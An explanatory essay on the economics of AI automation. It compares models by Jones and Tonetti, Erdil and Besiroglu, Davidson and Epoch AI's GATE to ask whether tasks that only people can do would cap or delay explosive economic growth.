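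Their economy has three inputs: ordinary labour, ordinary capital, and a scarce input that digital technology can't copy. They mainly have in mind the work of exceptional people who come up with new ideas, pick out the good ones or manage companies very well. When this input is plentiful, it has little effect on the economy. As machines and software make ordinary labour and capital more abundant, the scarce input limits output and takes a growing share of income. If ordinary labour and capital depend on it strongly enough, whichever of the two becomes more abundant falls in price and earns a smaller share of income.

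Benzell and colleagues wanted to explain why labour's share of income and interest rates had fallen together for decades. In a model with only labour and capital, automation that reduces labour's share should raise interest rates, at least for a while, because firms borrow to buy the new machines. In US non-financial companies, the share of income going to ordinary capital also fell, from 29.5 percent in 1984 to 17.1 percent in 2012. If the shares of labour and ordinary capital both fell, the share going to something else must have risen.

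Benzell and colleagues used US tax records to find out who was gaining. They found that most wages follow one statistical pattern, while those at the top follow another that allows for much more extreme incomes. About 3 percent of workers belong to the top group. That fraction has hardly changed since 1980, but the group's share of national income almost doubled by 2016. Chief executives are also paid more in companies and industries that use more information technology.

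This is what we would expect if a small human input were becoming more valuable, but the evidence for such a bottleneck is weak because the estimate of the scarce input's income also includes whatever companies earn beyond the normal costs of labour and capital. Some of this may reward unusual talent, as Benzell and colleagues argue, but some comes from patents, monopolies and established networks. The owner of a popular social network can collect such profits without contributing any unusual talent. If AI removed the need for exceptional people, those profits might remain, and growth might speed up anyway.

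In this model, a rising labour share might benefit only a few people. In the table, 99 percent of income goes to labour because everyone does the human-only work. If only 3 percent of people could do it, they would receive almost all of that income, and the other 97 percent would compete with machines. Growiec expects full automation to increase inequality more than partial automation does, because people can accumulate computers but each has only one brain. His prediction is plausible if the remaining work uses common skills, but less so if it requires genius.

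### What the argument requires

The difference in kind disappears if σ is 1 or more. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ equals 1, output can become infinite in finite time while people still do some of the tasks. Suppose machines do a share b of research tasks and a share β of production tasks, and better technology raises output in proportion. Using λ/φ, the measure of diminishing returns to research introduced earlier, the condition is:

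(λ/φ) × b / (1 − β) > 1

With the US estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ, and equal automation in research and production, machines would have to do about 76 percent of tasks for the explosion to happen, and the other 24 percent could stay human forever. If σ is even slightly below 1, however, a fixed human share eventually stops the explosion. Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof of the general condition.

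The argument also assumes that machines can't make people much better at the human tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, people do all the production and machines do all the research. Output still becomes infinite, because the machines' discoveries make each worker more productive without limit. Growth in that economy is explosive even though human work sets its rate. Baumol's examples show that productivity in human work is hard to predict. Jet travel greatly reduced the time a New York professor lost by giving a lecture in California, and the mass media created close substitutes for live performance whose productivity grew spectacularly. A recording lets five horn players reach millions of people, though it doesn't satisfy someone who wants to hear them in person.

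The human share also has to stay fixed. Growiec says that permanent stagnation requires an essential task that can never be fully automated. He also points out that engineers can divide a human sub-task into smaller parts and automate some of them, leaving people an ever smaller share. New tasks could raise that share if people had to invent them and do them at first.

Even if all these conditions hold, the argument doesn't establish when growth will slow. It applies equally to the economies in the earlier table with ceilings of 72 times and a million times their original output, and both would grow at the same rate in the long run. At 30 percent growth a year, output would increase 72-fold in about 16 years and a millionfold in about 53. Growth would slow before output reached either ceiling. When it slows depends on how quickly machines improve and spread, which Jones and Tonetti try to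 estimate with simulations.

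## The case that human tasks slow growth long before the limit

Human tasks can slow an economy long before it nears its output ceiling. Even if machines will one day do everything, with σ below 1 the tasks that people still do hold back output until then. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate, but this requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. At a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones said, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" One example was driverless cars. Several finished a desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

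Jones also takes seriously the possibility that AI won't speed up growth at all. Growth might have slowed without electricity, engines and semiconductors, and AI may be just the latest invention that keeps it at 2 percent a year.

The numbers behind this view come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, then use the same model to simulate the future. They still describe the numbers in the March 2026 version as preliminary.

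### Counting automated tasks

No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used an AI tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to estimate it. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or more important tasks, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens in car factories. Every task had to be something that people could do in principle and that the industry already did in 1950. They then asked how much of each task machines did in various years, and took a simple average.

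By this count, machines' share of tasks in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The lists leave out tasks that have appeared since 1950. If many of those went to people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory suggests, the count overstates how fast automation happened.

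Jones and Tonetti use the count to explain productivity growth, which is the part of output growth that doesn't come from having more machines or from having more or better-educated workers. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in private business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, it has two sources:

productivity growth = people's improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

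People's improvement is how much better people get at a given task, plus anything else that raises output across all tasks, such as better product quality. The last part of the formula is the extra growth from using machines, if they improve faster than people.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth and income data, which imply that labour as a whole became 2.3 percent more effective each year. This could happen even if no one got better at their work, because automation concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of human tasks a year makes labour about 2.4 percent more effective. That accounts for the whole 2.3 percent and puts people's own improvement at −0.1 percent a year. Machines must therefore account for 1.3 points of growth. Since capital earned 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 points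 a year faster than people.

The gap was at least 3 points in every industry that Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 points in the computer industry. Even so, capital as a whole became 1 percent less effective each year in private business, because automation spreads the available machines over more tasks.

People have hardly improved in 70 years at doing tasks without machines, apart from the effect of more education, which the official data already remove. Jones and Tonetti think today's college graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

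The calculation also assumes that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average task that people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people are slow at use a lot of labour, so machines would tend to take those over first. If machines often took over tasks that used little labour, the true gap would be smaller than 3.6 points.

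### Freezing automation in 1950

How much of past growth came from automation depends on whether we count only the switch from worker to machine or also the machine's later improvement. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much economic growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google added little in their first year but have added a great deal since.

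To measure the gains from automation after 1950, they imagine that firms stopped handing tasks to machines that year. Machines would have kept improving as fast as they did, but only at the third of tasks they already performed. By 2023, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over the 73 years, instead of about 140 percent.

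Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of the growth since then in retail, software and car manufacturing, but only 20 percent in computers. The losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

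The estimate for private business changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | at least 2.2 | at least 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | at least 3.6 | at least 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | at least 6.2 | at least 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with half the measured pace of automation | at least 0.1 | not given |

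A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is more troubling because machines' measured lead almost vanishes if the AI tool overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti don't report a loss for that case, but their method would put the minimum loss at a few percent. Almost all of the growth could then have come from people getting better at their tasks, or from other sources. These are minimum figures, so machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

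In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT for the count the key "weak link" in the results. They plan to repeat the count many times to find out how much the answers vary. The January version put machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth.

The thought experiment also assumes that research would have gone on as before. But if firms couldn't have given machines new tasks, inventors would have had less reason to improve machines and more reason to help people work better. The result isn't evidence for weak links, because Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1. If they are right about that and about the pace of automation, the result shows how quickly a fixed set of human tasks can slow an economy. People in the thought experiment would have kept two thirds of all tasks, though,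 far more than in a nearly automated economy.

### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines suddenly did an unlimited amount of certain tasks. If those tasks now receive a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The table shows the gains for other values of σ and for the earlier example of cognitive work (anything that a remote worker could do with a computer), which is assumed to earn a third of GDP.

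| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti give the figure for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 as 18 percent, though their formula gives a result closer to 19. In a similar calculation in his essay, Jones finds that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives the same increase with σ at 0.2, and an increase of 35 percent with σ at 0.3.

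These gains are small because the calculation leaves out most of what people expect AI to do. In it, the unlimited software does only the tasks software does today, and replaced workers add nothing elsewhere. The economy doesn't use its extra income to build more machines, and research goes no faster, even though much of research is cognitive work. The calculation therefore shows only that a very large improvement in a few tasks has a limited direct effect if σ is low. To find out how growth would change over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines, research and automation develop together.

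### Three futures for the last tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy always spends the same fraction of its output on research. Research adds to a single stock of ideas, which makes machines better at every task by the same percentage. Ideas also make people better at their tasks, but much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

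Some tasks are harder for machines than others. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate one task after another, starting with those that suit machines best. Jones and Tonetti set the difficulty of the tasks so that the model roughly reproduces the share of tasks that machines did and the share of income that capital earned in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023.

The past can't tell them how hard the very last tasks are, so they try three possibilities:

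- Machines never become able to do the last 3 percent of tasks.
- The share of tasks that people do fades towards zero but never reaches it.
- Machines can do every task once wages are high enough to make it worthwhile, so full automation arrives at a definite date.

They also run the model with two rates of machine improvement, keeping σ at 0.3 in both cases. In the private-business case, machines throughout the economy keep improving as fast as they have in US business as a whole. In the computer case, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

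| | Private-business case | Computer case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth of income per person in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |

In the private-business case, the three futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth speeds up in all of them, but so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if it had kept growing at 2 percent. Eventually they diverge. With full automation, growth explodes and capital gets all the income. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and workers get all the income. If the human share of tasks falls towards zero, growth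 keeps rising and capital's share of income stays at a little over a third.

The paths stay together for so long mainly because automation is slow. If the human share of tasks fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 110 years to drop from 19 percent to 3 percent. Automation speeds up somewhat in the simulation, but for decades it makes no difference whether machines could do the last few tasks, because automation hasn't reached those tasks yet. The ceiling on output is also far off. By the calculation used earlier for 1 and 5 percent, an economy where people always do 3 percent of tasks could produce about 18 times as much as in 2023, even if people never got better at those tasks. In 75 years of growth at 2 to 3 percent a year, income would rise only about sixfold.

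If AI develops this way, a law reserving 3 percent of tasks for people would barely reduce output until near the end of the century. But growth wouldn't be fast before then even without the law, because machines still couldn't do a much larger set of tasks cheaply enough.

In the computer case, by contrast, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, so the two economies diverge within about 40 years. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the usual US rate. The US economy hasn't moved to such a path, so the dates are better read as years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

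Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* that the effects on growth are likely to look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades. This describes only one of the two cases, because in the computer case growth is already three times its usual rate after ten years. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

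### One stock of ideas for every task

The simplest assumption in these simulations is that research improves machines equally at every task. It may also be the assumption that slows growth most. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because the tasks that most limit output are the most profitable to improve. If the last 3 percent of tasks took almost all of the economy's spending, almost all the rewards for invention would come from improving those tasks.

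This is a good objection, but the historical data partly answer it. Companies had the same incentive when they automated threshing, typing and spot-welding, so the pace of 1.7 percent a year already includes whatever they achieved by aiming at expensive tasks. The objection is stronger for the future, when fewer human tasks are left and each takes a larger share of spending. Even then, a strong incentive doesn't guarantee that a task can be automated.

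The essay also points out that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. A better AI system can help design the next one within months. In the model, however, it speeds up research only by raising the output of the whole economy, a fixed fraction of which funds research. If AI can accelerate AI research much faster than that, the simulations leave out the process that AI developers consider most important.

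Another suggestion is to add digital workers, AI systems that the economy can multiply through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they do well enough, and the economy can already build more of them. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if they improved or multiplied faster. The disagreement would then be about how fast automation happens.

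The essay's last objection is that AI can help people do a task without taking it over. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but a task can have smaller parts, and many people now share tasks with AI. If better AI made a nurse or an electrician much more productive at the work that remains, the weak links would get stronger without being automated. In the simulations, people improve by only 0.5 percent a year. If they improved by 3 percent a year, even an economy whose people kept some tasks forever would grow by 3 percent a year in the long run. The historical estimate of people's improvement, −0.1 percent a year, suggests that this hasn't happened much so far, but if automation ran at half the measured pace, the improvement could have been as high as 1.1 percent a year.

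The essay offers no alternative simulations, and it concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building one.

### How strongly growth feeds on itself

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in their model with a number called Φ (phi), the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in total output eventually raises output per person. With 1 percent more output, the economy spends 1 percent more on research and discovers more ideas. These ideas improve machines and people, lead firms to automate more tasks, and leave more income to invest in machines. Φ applies to the future in which the human share fades towards zero.

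In the private-business case, Φ is 0.95. A 1 percent increase in output leads to a further increase of 0.95 percent, then another of about 0.90 percent, and so on. These further increases add up to 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, which starts a new series of increases every year, so in the long run income per person grows by 19 percent a year. That is close to explosive by ordinary standards, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still below 3 percent in 2060. If the population stopped growing, income would eventually stop growing too.

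In the computer case, Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the one before. Output therefore becomes infinite within a finite time, even without population growth. A simplified version of the model, with the same Φ and the same starting growth rate, reaches that point after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because machines need that long to take over nearly all of the remaining human tasks.

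The long-run prediction changes completely when Φ passes 1, and 0.95 is very close to 1. Lowering Φ from 0.95 to 0.90 would cut long-run growth from 19 percent a year to 9. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula implies that raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise Φ from about 1 to about 1.3 if nothing else changed, while halving the pace of automation would lower it to about 0.6. The forecast therefore depends on the count of automated tasks as much as the account of past growth does.

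Jones and Tonetti also assume that a 1 percent increase in research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas, close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that AI could change this relationship by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. If the yield rose only slightly, to 0.36 percent, Φ would be above 1 in the private-business case too.

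The forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive to this threshold. In the January version, Φ was above 1 in the main simulation, so growth was bound to explode eventually. But Jones and Tonetti found that income in 2060 would be 19 percent higher than with steady growth, compared with 13 percent higher in the March version. Slightly stronger feedback makes an enormous difference eventually, but its effect builds slowly when growth starts at 2 percent. Fast growth by 2040 would require a much larger change, such as the change in the pace of machine improvement in the computer case.

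### Whether the past is a guide to the pace

Both cases base the speed of automation on past data. The data for private business end in 2023 and those for the computer industry in 2017, so they contain little or nothing about the effects of recent AI. In July 2026, the blogger Bayesian Investor argued that this makes them a poor guide. In the blogger's view, AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when they began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. Automation used to need a new invention for almost every task, which is why some tasks took so long to automate. A general-purpose AI, and robots controlled by it, could take over many tasks at once.

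Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other shortages would still limit growth, but human labour mostly wouldn't.

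In the simulations, faster improvement in machines raises growth in 2040 from 2.2 percent in the private-business case to 9.6 percent in the computer case, even though σ is the same in both. These results don't support the blogger Bayesian Investor's claim that the slow growth in Jones's forecasts is due almost entirely to the low value of σ, which is 0.2 in the version the post discusses. But Bayesian Investor is right that σ matters much less once machines do everything, since the economy can then expand every task together.

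Bayesian Investor also expects Jones's model to give much the same growth forecast under the blogger's own assumptions, but doesn't run the model. The equation for a fully automated economy allows a rough check. Suppose full automation arrives in 2030, in an economy that, like the earlier example, would grow by 3 percent a year without better machines. If machines then improve by 10 percent a year, about as fast as in the computer case, growth starts at 13 percent and reaches 30 percent in about 2041. Faster research could make that happen sooner. So if AI and robots can do all the work that growth depends on by 2030, growth of 30 percent by about 2040 is a reasonable forecast.

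The evidence for that starting point is much weaker. The blogger Bayesian Investor relies on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and on similar progress in other tests. These mostly measure computer work. The blogger predicts that the same pattern will hold for physical work, because robots have learned some dexterous tasks and, in the blogger's view, only ordinary engineering problems remain.

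Automation would also have to be much faster than in the past. To reduce the human share from 19 percent to 3 percent in ten years, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is ten times the average for US business since 1950 and four times the pace in the computer industry. We can't conclude from past automation that such a pace is impossible, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks as generally as AI can. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion that growth will accelerate slowly depends on the pace staying within its past range.

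If machines took over all but 3 percent of tasks within ten years, people's remaining work would become the limit much sooner than in either simulation. Even then, the economy could grow to about 18 times its 2023 output before reaching its ceiling. Until then, its growth would depend largely on how quickly it could build the machines.

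## The case that near-full automation brings decades of similar growth

If machines took over nearly all tasks within a decade or two, an economy that still needed a little human labor would spend the following years building the same machines as a fully automated one, to do the same work. The fully automated economy would have an advantage only in the last few tasks, and there might be plenty of people to do those for a while. On this view, the need for people eventually limits output, but that limit is too far away to matter much for a takeoff.

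### A large jump in a short time

Economists distinguish a growth effect, which permanently changes the growth rate, from a level effect, which raises output once. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a large, rapid level effect is enough to produce explosive growth. In their example, people keep 10 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5. Machines do an unlimited amount of the other tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining 10 percent. Output then rises a hundredfold, which matches the formula for the ceiling with reallocation.

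A hundredfold increase over ten years means average growth of 58 percent a year. Even over 17 years, growth would average 31 percent, just above the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Growth might then fall back to 2 percent a year, but the takeoff would already have happened while people still did a tenth of the tasks.

The size of the jump depends heavily on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the US economy that range from 0.45 to 0.87. If people keep 10 percent of tasks, output would jump 66-fold at the lowest estimate and about 49 million-fold at the highest. The higher figure isn't realistic because no economy could supply enough machine work to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that their formula exaggerates the gains when σ is close to 1. If people kept 25 percent of tasks and σ were a third, output would rise only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think human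 tasks could then quite plausibly prevent explosive growth.

They consider this argument weaker than their arguments about full automation, partly because the supply of machine work is far from unlimited. They estimated at the time that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers as capable as people, while the human workforce is about 3.6 billion. But a shortage of machines would slow a fully automated economy too, so the more it limits growth, the less it matters whether people keep a few tasks.

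Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing hardware to replace one worker costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology. This calculation leaves out the cost of robots. It also relies on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, which could easily be ten times too low. If it is, explosive growth would be unlikely at those hardware prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

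### How long the two economies look alike

A simple bound shows how long an economy with a ceiling can keep up fast growth. Its headroom is the ceiling divided by current output. If output grows at a steady rate g, then:

years until output reaches the ceiling = ln(headroom) / g

Here g is a continuously compounded growth rate, measured in log points, so growth of 20 log points a year is about 22 percent a year. If people keep 1 percent of tasks and freed workers move to those tasks, the ceiling on output is 10,000 times its current level when σ is 0.5 and 720 times when σ is 0.3. At 20 log points a year, the economy would reach those ceilings in 46 and 33 years, respectively. If freed workers don't move to those tasks and σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 7 times current output, and the economy would reach it in 10 years.

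These times are upper limits, because growth slows before output reaches the ceiling. The CES formula also shows how much it slows. Once people do only the human tasks, each 1 percent increase in machine work raises output by machines' share of spending, which is:

machines' share = 1 − (output / ceiling)^((1 − σ)/σ)

At σ = 0.5, an economy at a tenth of its ceiling still gets 90 percent of the growth it would have under full automation, and an economy at half its ceiling gets 50 percent. At σ = 0.3, growth stays high for longer and then drops more suddenly, so an economy at half its ceiling still gets 80 percent.

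The table applies this to the three ceilings. Machine work starts equal to the work of the whole human workforce and grows by 20 log points a year in every column. People don't get better at their tasks.

| Year | Growth under full automation (log points) | Ceiling of 10,000 times | Ceiling of 720 times | Ceiling of 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
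| 30 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the two higher ceilings, nobody could tell from the first 20 years of growth figures whether people would always keep 1 percent of tasks. By year 20, output would be about 55 times its starting level. With the lowest ceiling, growth would halve within ten years. An economy where people keep 1 percent of tasks can therefore grow like a fully automated one for decades or for only a few years, depending on σ and on whether freed workers can do the remaining work.

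If people improved at their tasks by 2 log points a year, the ceiling would rise at that rate too, and the 33 years would become about 37. Faster growth would shorten that period by using up the headroom sooner. The table also assumes that machines keep getting cheaper. Output in the capped economies eventually grows more slowly than machine work, so if machines stopped getting cheaper, these economies couldn't afford to keep adding them at the same pace, and growth would begin to slow somewhat earlier.

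### Capping automation in a takeoff model

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff in which automation, investment and research speed one another up. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used in the largest training run so far, meaning the number of calculations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The user sets how much effective compute AI needs to do 20 percent of tasks and how much it needs to do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought the second amount was most likely about 10,000 times the first but could be anywhere from ten to a billion times.

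Two feedback loops determine how quickly AI crosses this gap. Impressive AI systems attract investment that pays for larger training runs, and AI speeds up the research that produces better chips and algorithms. In Davidson's version, a large enough training run always leads to full automation.

The forum user aog changed that assumption in *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* (2023), arguing that laws and customers' preferences might keep humans doing some tasks. In aog's version, automation proceeds as in the original model until it reaches a fixed cap, then stops permanently.

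| Share of tasks people always keep | Years of double-digit growth | Year it ends | Peak growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | never | 85% |
| 1% | 63 | 2100 | 81% |
| 5% | 47 | 2084 | 71% |
| 10% | 34 | 2072 | 60% |
| 20% | 14 | 2052 | 44% |
| 40% | 10 | 2048 | 23% |
| 60% | 5 | 2049 | 12% |
| 80% | 0 | – | 6% |

The dates are a forecast from the time of GPT-4, so the peak growth rates and the lengths of the periods of fast growth are more useful. Keeping 5 percent of tasks human lowers peak growth by only 14 percentage points and still leaves 47 years of double-digit growth, enough to multiply output at least 88-fold. Keeping 1 percent of tasks human hardly changes the peak. In that case the fast growth ends in 2100, which may be the last year of the simulation.

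The results also show that an economy where people keep 40 percent of tasks wouldn't resemble a fully automated one. It would still grow much faster than today's for a while, but growth would peak at 23 percent and stay in double digits for just ten years.

In a second experiment, aog let AI do every task eventually but made some of them much harder to automate. When a tenth of tasks needed a billion times more effective compute than the rest, growth peaked at 60 percent instead of 109 percent. (The 109 percent is higher than the peak in the table because aog also changed how automation starts.) Full automation came 15 years after growth first reached double digits, instead of five. In some of these runs, growth was fastest before full automation. The remaining human tasks slowed growth considerably but didn't prevent the takeoff.

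The experiments show that this model can produce decades of explosive growth with a permanent human share. We can't tell from them how likely that is, because the published tables vary the difficulty of automation but not σ.

### GATE and the road to full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* builds on similar ideas but models investment in more detail. The modelled economy invests in chips, ordinary capital such as buildings, and research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing power trains larger AI systems, which can do more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. By default, AI can do 10 percent of labour tasks at the start and all of them once the largest training run is big enough.

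Human and digital workers together produce a combined amount of labour, T, from tasks with σ at about 0.61. Output then depends on this labour and on ordinary capital, K:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

The technology term, A, stays constant, so AI raises output only by supplying more labour. A single planner chooses all investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time and, by default, knows how automation will unfold.

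In the default simulation of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles: developers who invest too little because others share the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who can't move to other tasks. Even with all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around the time of full automation.

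*GATE* assumes that AI can eventually do every task, so its economy only passes through 30 or 40 percent automation, and these results don't show how an economy that stopped there would grow. By the ceiling formula, unlimited machine work on 30 percent of tasks would multiply output by about 2.5 if all the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks. An economy growing 20 percent a year would reach that limit in five years. Growth stays high in the simulation because AI keeps taking over more tasks.

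The permanent case is much more favourable when the human share is small. With σ at 0.61, an economy that stopped at 95 percent automation could still grow to about 2,000 times its original output, which would take 38 years at 20 log points a year. GATE's assumptions therefore support decades of similar growth. This conclusion follows from the value of σ and the free movement of workers rather than from the growth rates that Potlogea and Ho report for partial automation.

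A permanent cap could also reduce investment. GATE's planner spends heavily on AI long before it pays off, because the planner expects AI to replace all human labour. In the investor-uncertainty setting, initial AI investment falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent when investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and developers also capture only part of the benefits of their research. But investors who expected automation to stop at 95 percent would have less reason to cut spending.

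The default simulation is too fast. In it, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. It leaves out the robots that physical work would need and the time companies take to adopt new technology, though it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. The default results are therefore better evidence about which assumptions produce fast growth than about when that growth will come.

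### Slow deployment and scarce capital

The rapid-automation argument fails if automation is too slow. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a large gain in output could arrive too gradually for growth to become explosive, but they doubt that full automation would take more than 30 to 40 years after AI's first noticeable effects on the economy. A hundredfold increase in output spread evenly over 40 years would mean growth of 12 percent a year.

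Growth would be uneven, though. Suppose machines take over the same number of tasks each year for 40 years, until people do only 10 percent of them. With σ at 0.5, unlimited machine work on each automated task and all workers moving to the remaining tasks, growth would start at just under 5 percent a year. It would pass 30 percent only in the last three years and reach 50 percent in the final one. Later tasks add more to growth because each one is a larger share of the work still left to people.

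Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow automation would end in explosive growth. Their argument is much stronger for the fully automated economy than for the nearly automated one, which never gets the gains from automating the last tasks. The argument also depends on machines taking over a constant number of tasks each year. If machines instead took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the average Jones and Tonetti measured for US business, growth in the same example would stay at about 3.5 percent.

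*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also allows for slow adjustment by modeling displaced workers who have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, though the paper also considers a substantial and an extreme scenario.

Building ordinary capital also takes time. GATE starts with a world capital stock of $450 trillion and annual output of $110 trillion, and 6.5 percent of the capital wears out each year. To replace the worn-out capital and expand the stock by 20 percent in the first year, the world would have to invest about $119 trillion, more than its entire output. Fast growth in GATE therefore requires digital workers to produce much more with relatively little extra equipment and building space. That seems plausible for software but much less so for construction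 or transport. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and at times reached about 15 percent, so explosive growth would be only twice the highest rate on record, and AI would help achieve it. But China could copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed.

Natural resources seem less likely to limit growth soon. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so Erdil and Besiroglu infer that land use could grow roughly a hundredfold. They conclude that explosive growth would still be possible if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. However, a hundredfold increase over 20 years averages 26 percent a year, slightly below their own threshold for explosive growth.

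Most of these obstacles make it more likely that the two economies would grow alike, even though all of them make very fast growth less likely. Slow adoption, expensive factories and scarce land hold back a fully automated economy too. If they held growth to 10 log points a year, an economy with a ceiling of 720 times its current output could sustain that rate for up to 66 years instead of 33. If land limited output to a hundred times today's level, both economies would reach that limit long before the human tasks mattered much.

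### How much depends on σ

The more serious objection is that the headroom may be much smaller than these models assume. The example from Erdil and Besiroglu uses a σ of 0.5, and *GATE* uses about 0.61. Both rely on the same survey of estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The survey also measures how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, which may differ from the elasticity between tasks.

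The table shows the most years that a nearly automated economy could grow by 20 log points a year, according to the earlier bound. The last column starts from the partly automated US economy of 2023, using Jones and Tonetti's data. The others start from an economy where people do everything.

| Human-only share | Do freed workers move? | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.3, from the 2023 economy |
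|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 59 | 46 | 33 | 22 |
| 1% | no | 36 | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| 5% | yes | 38 | 30 | 21 | 11 |
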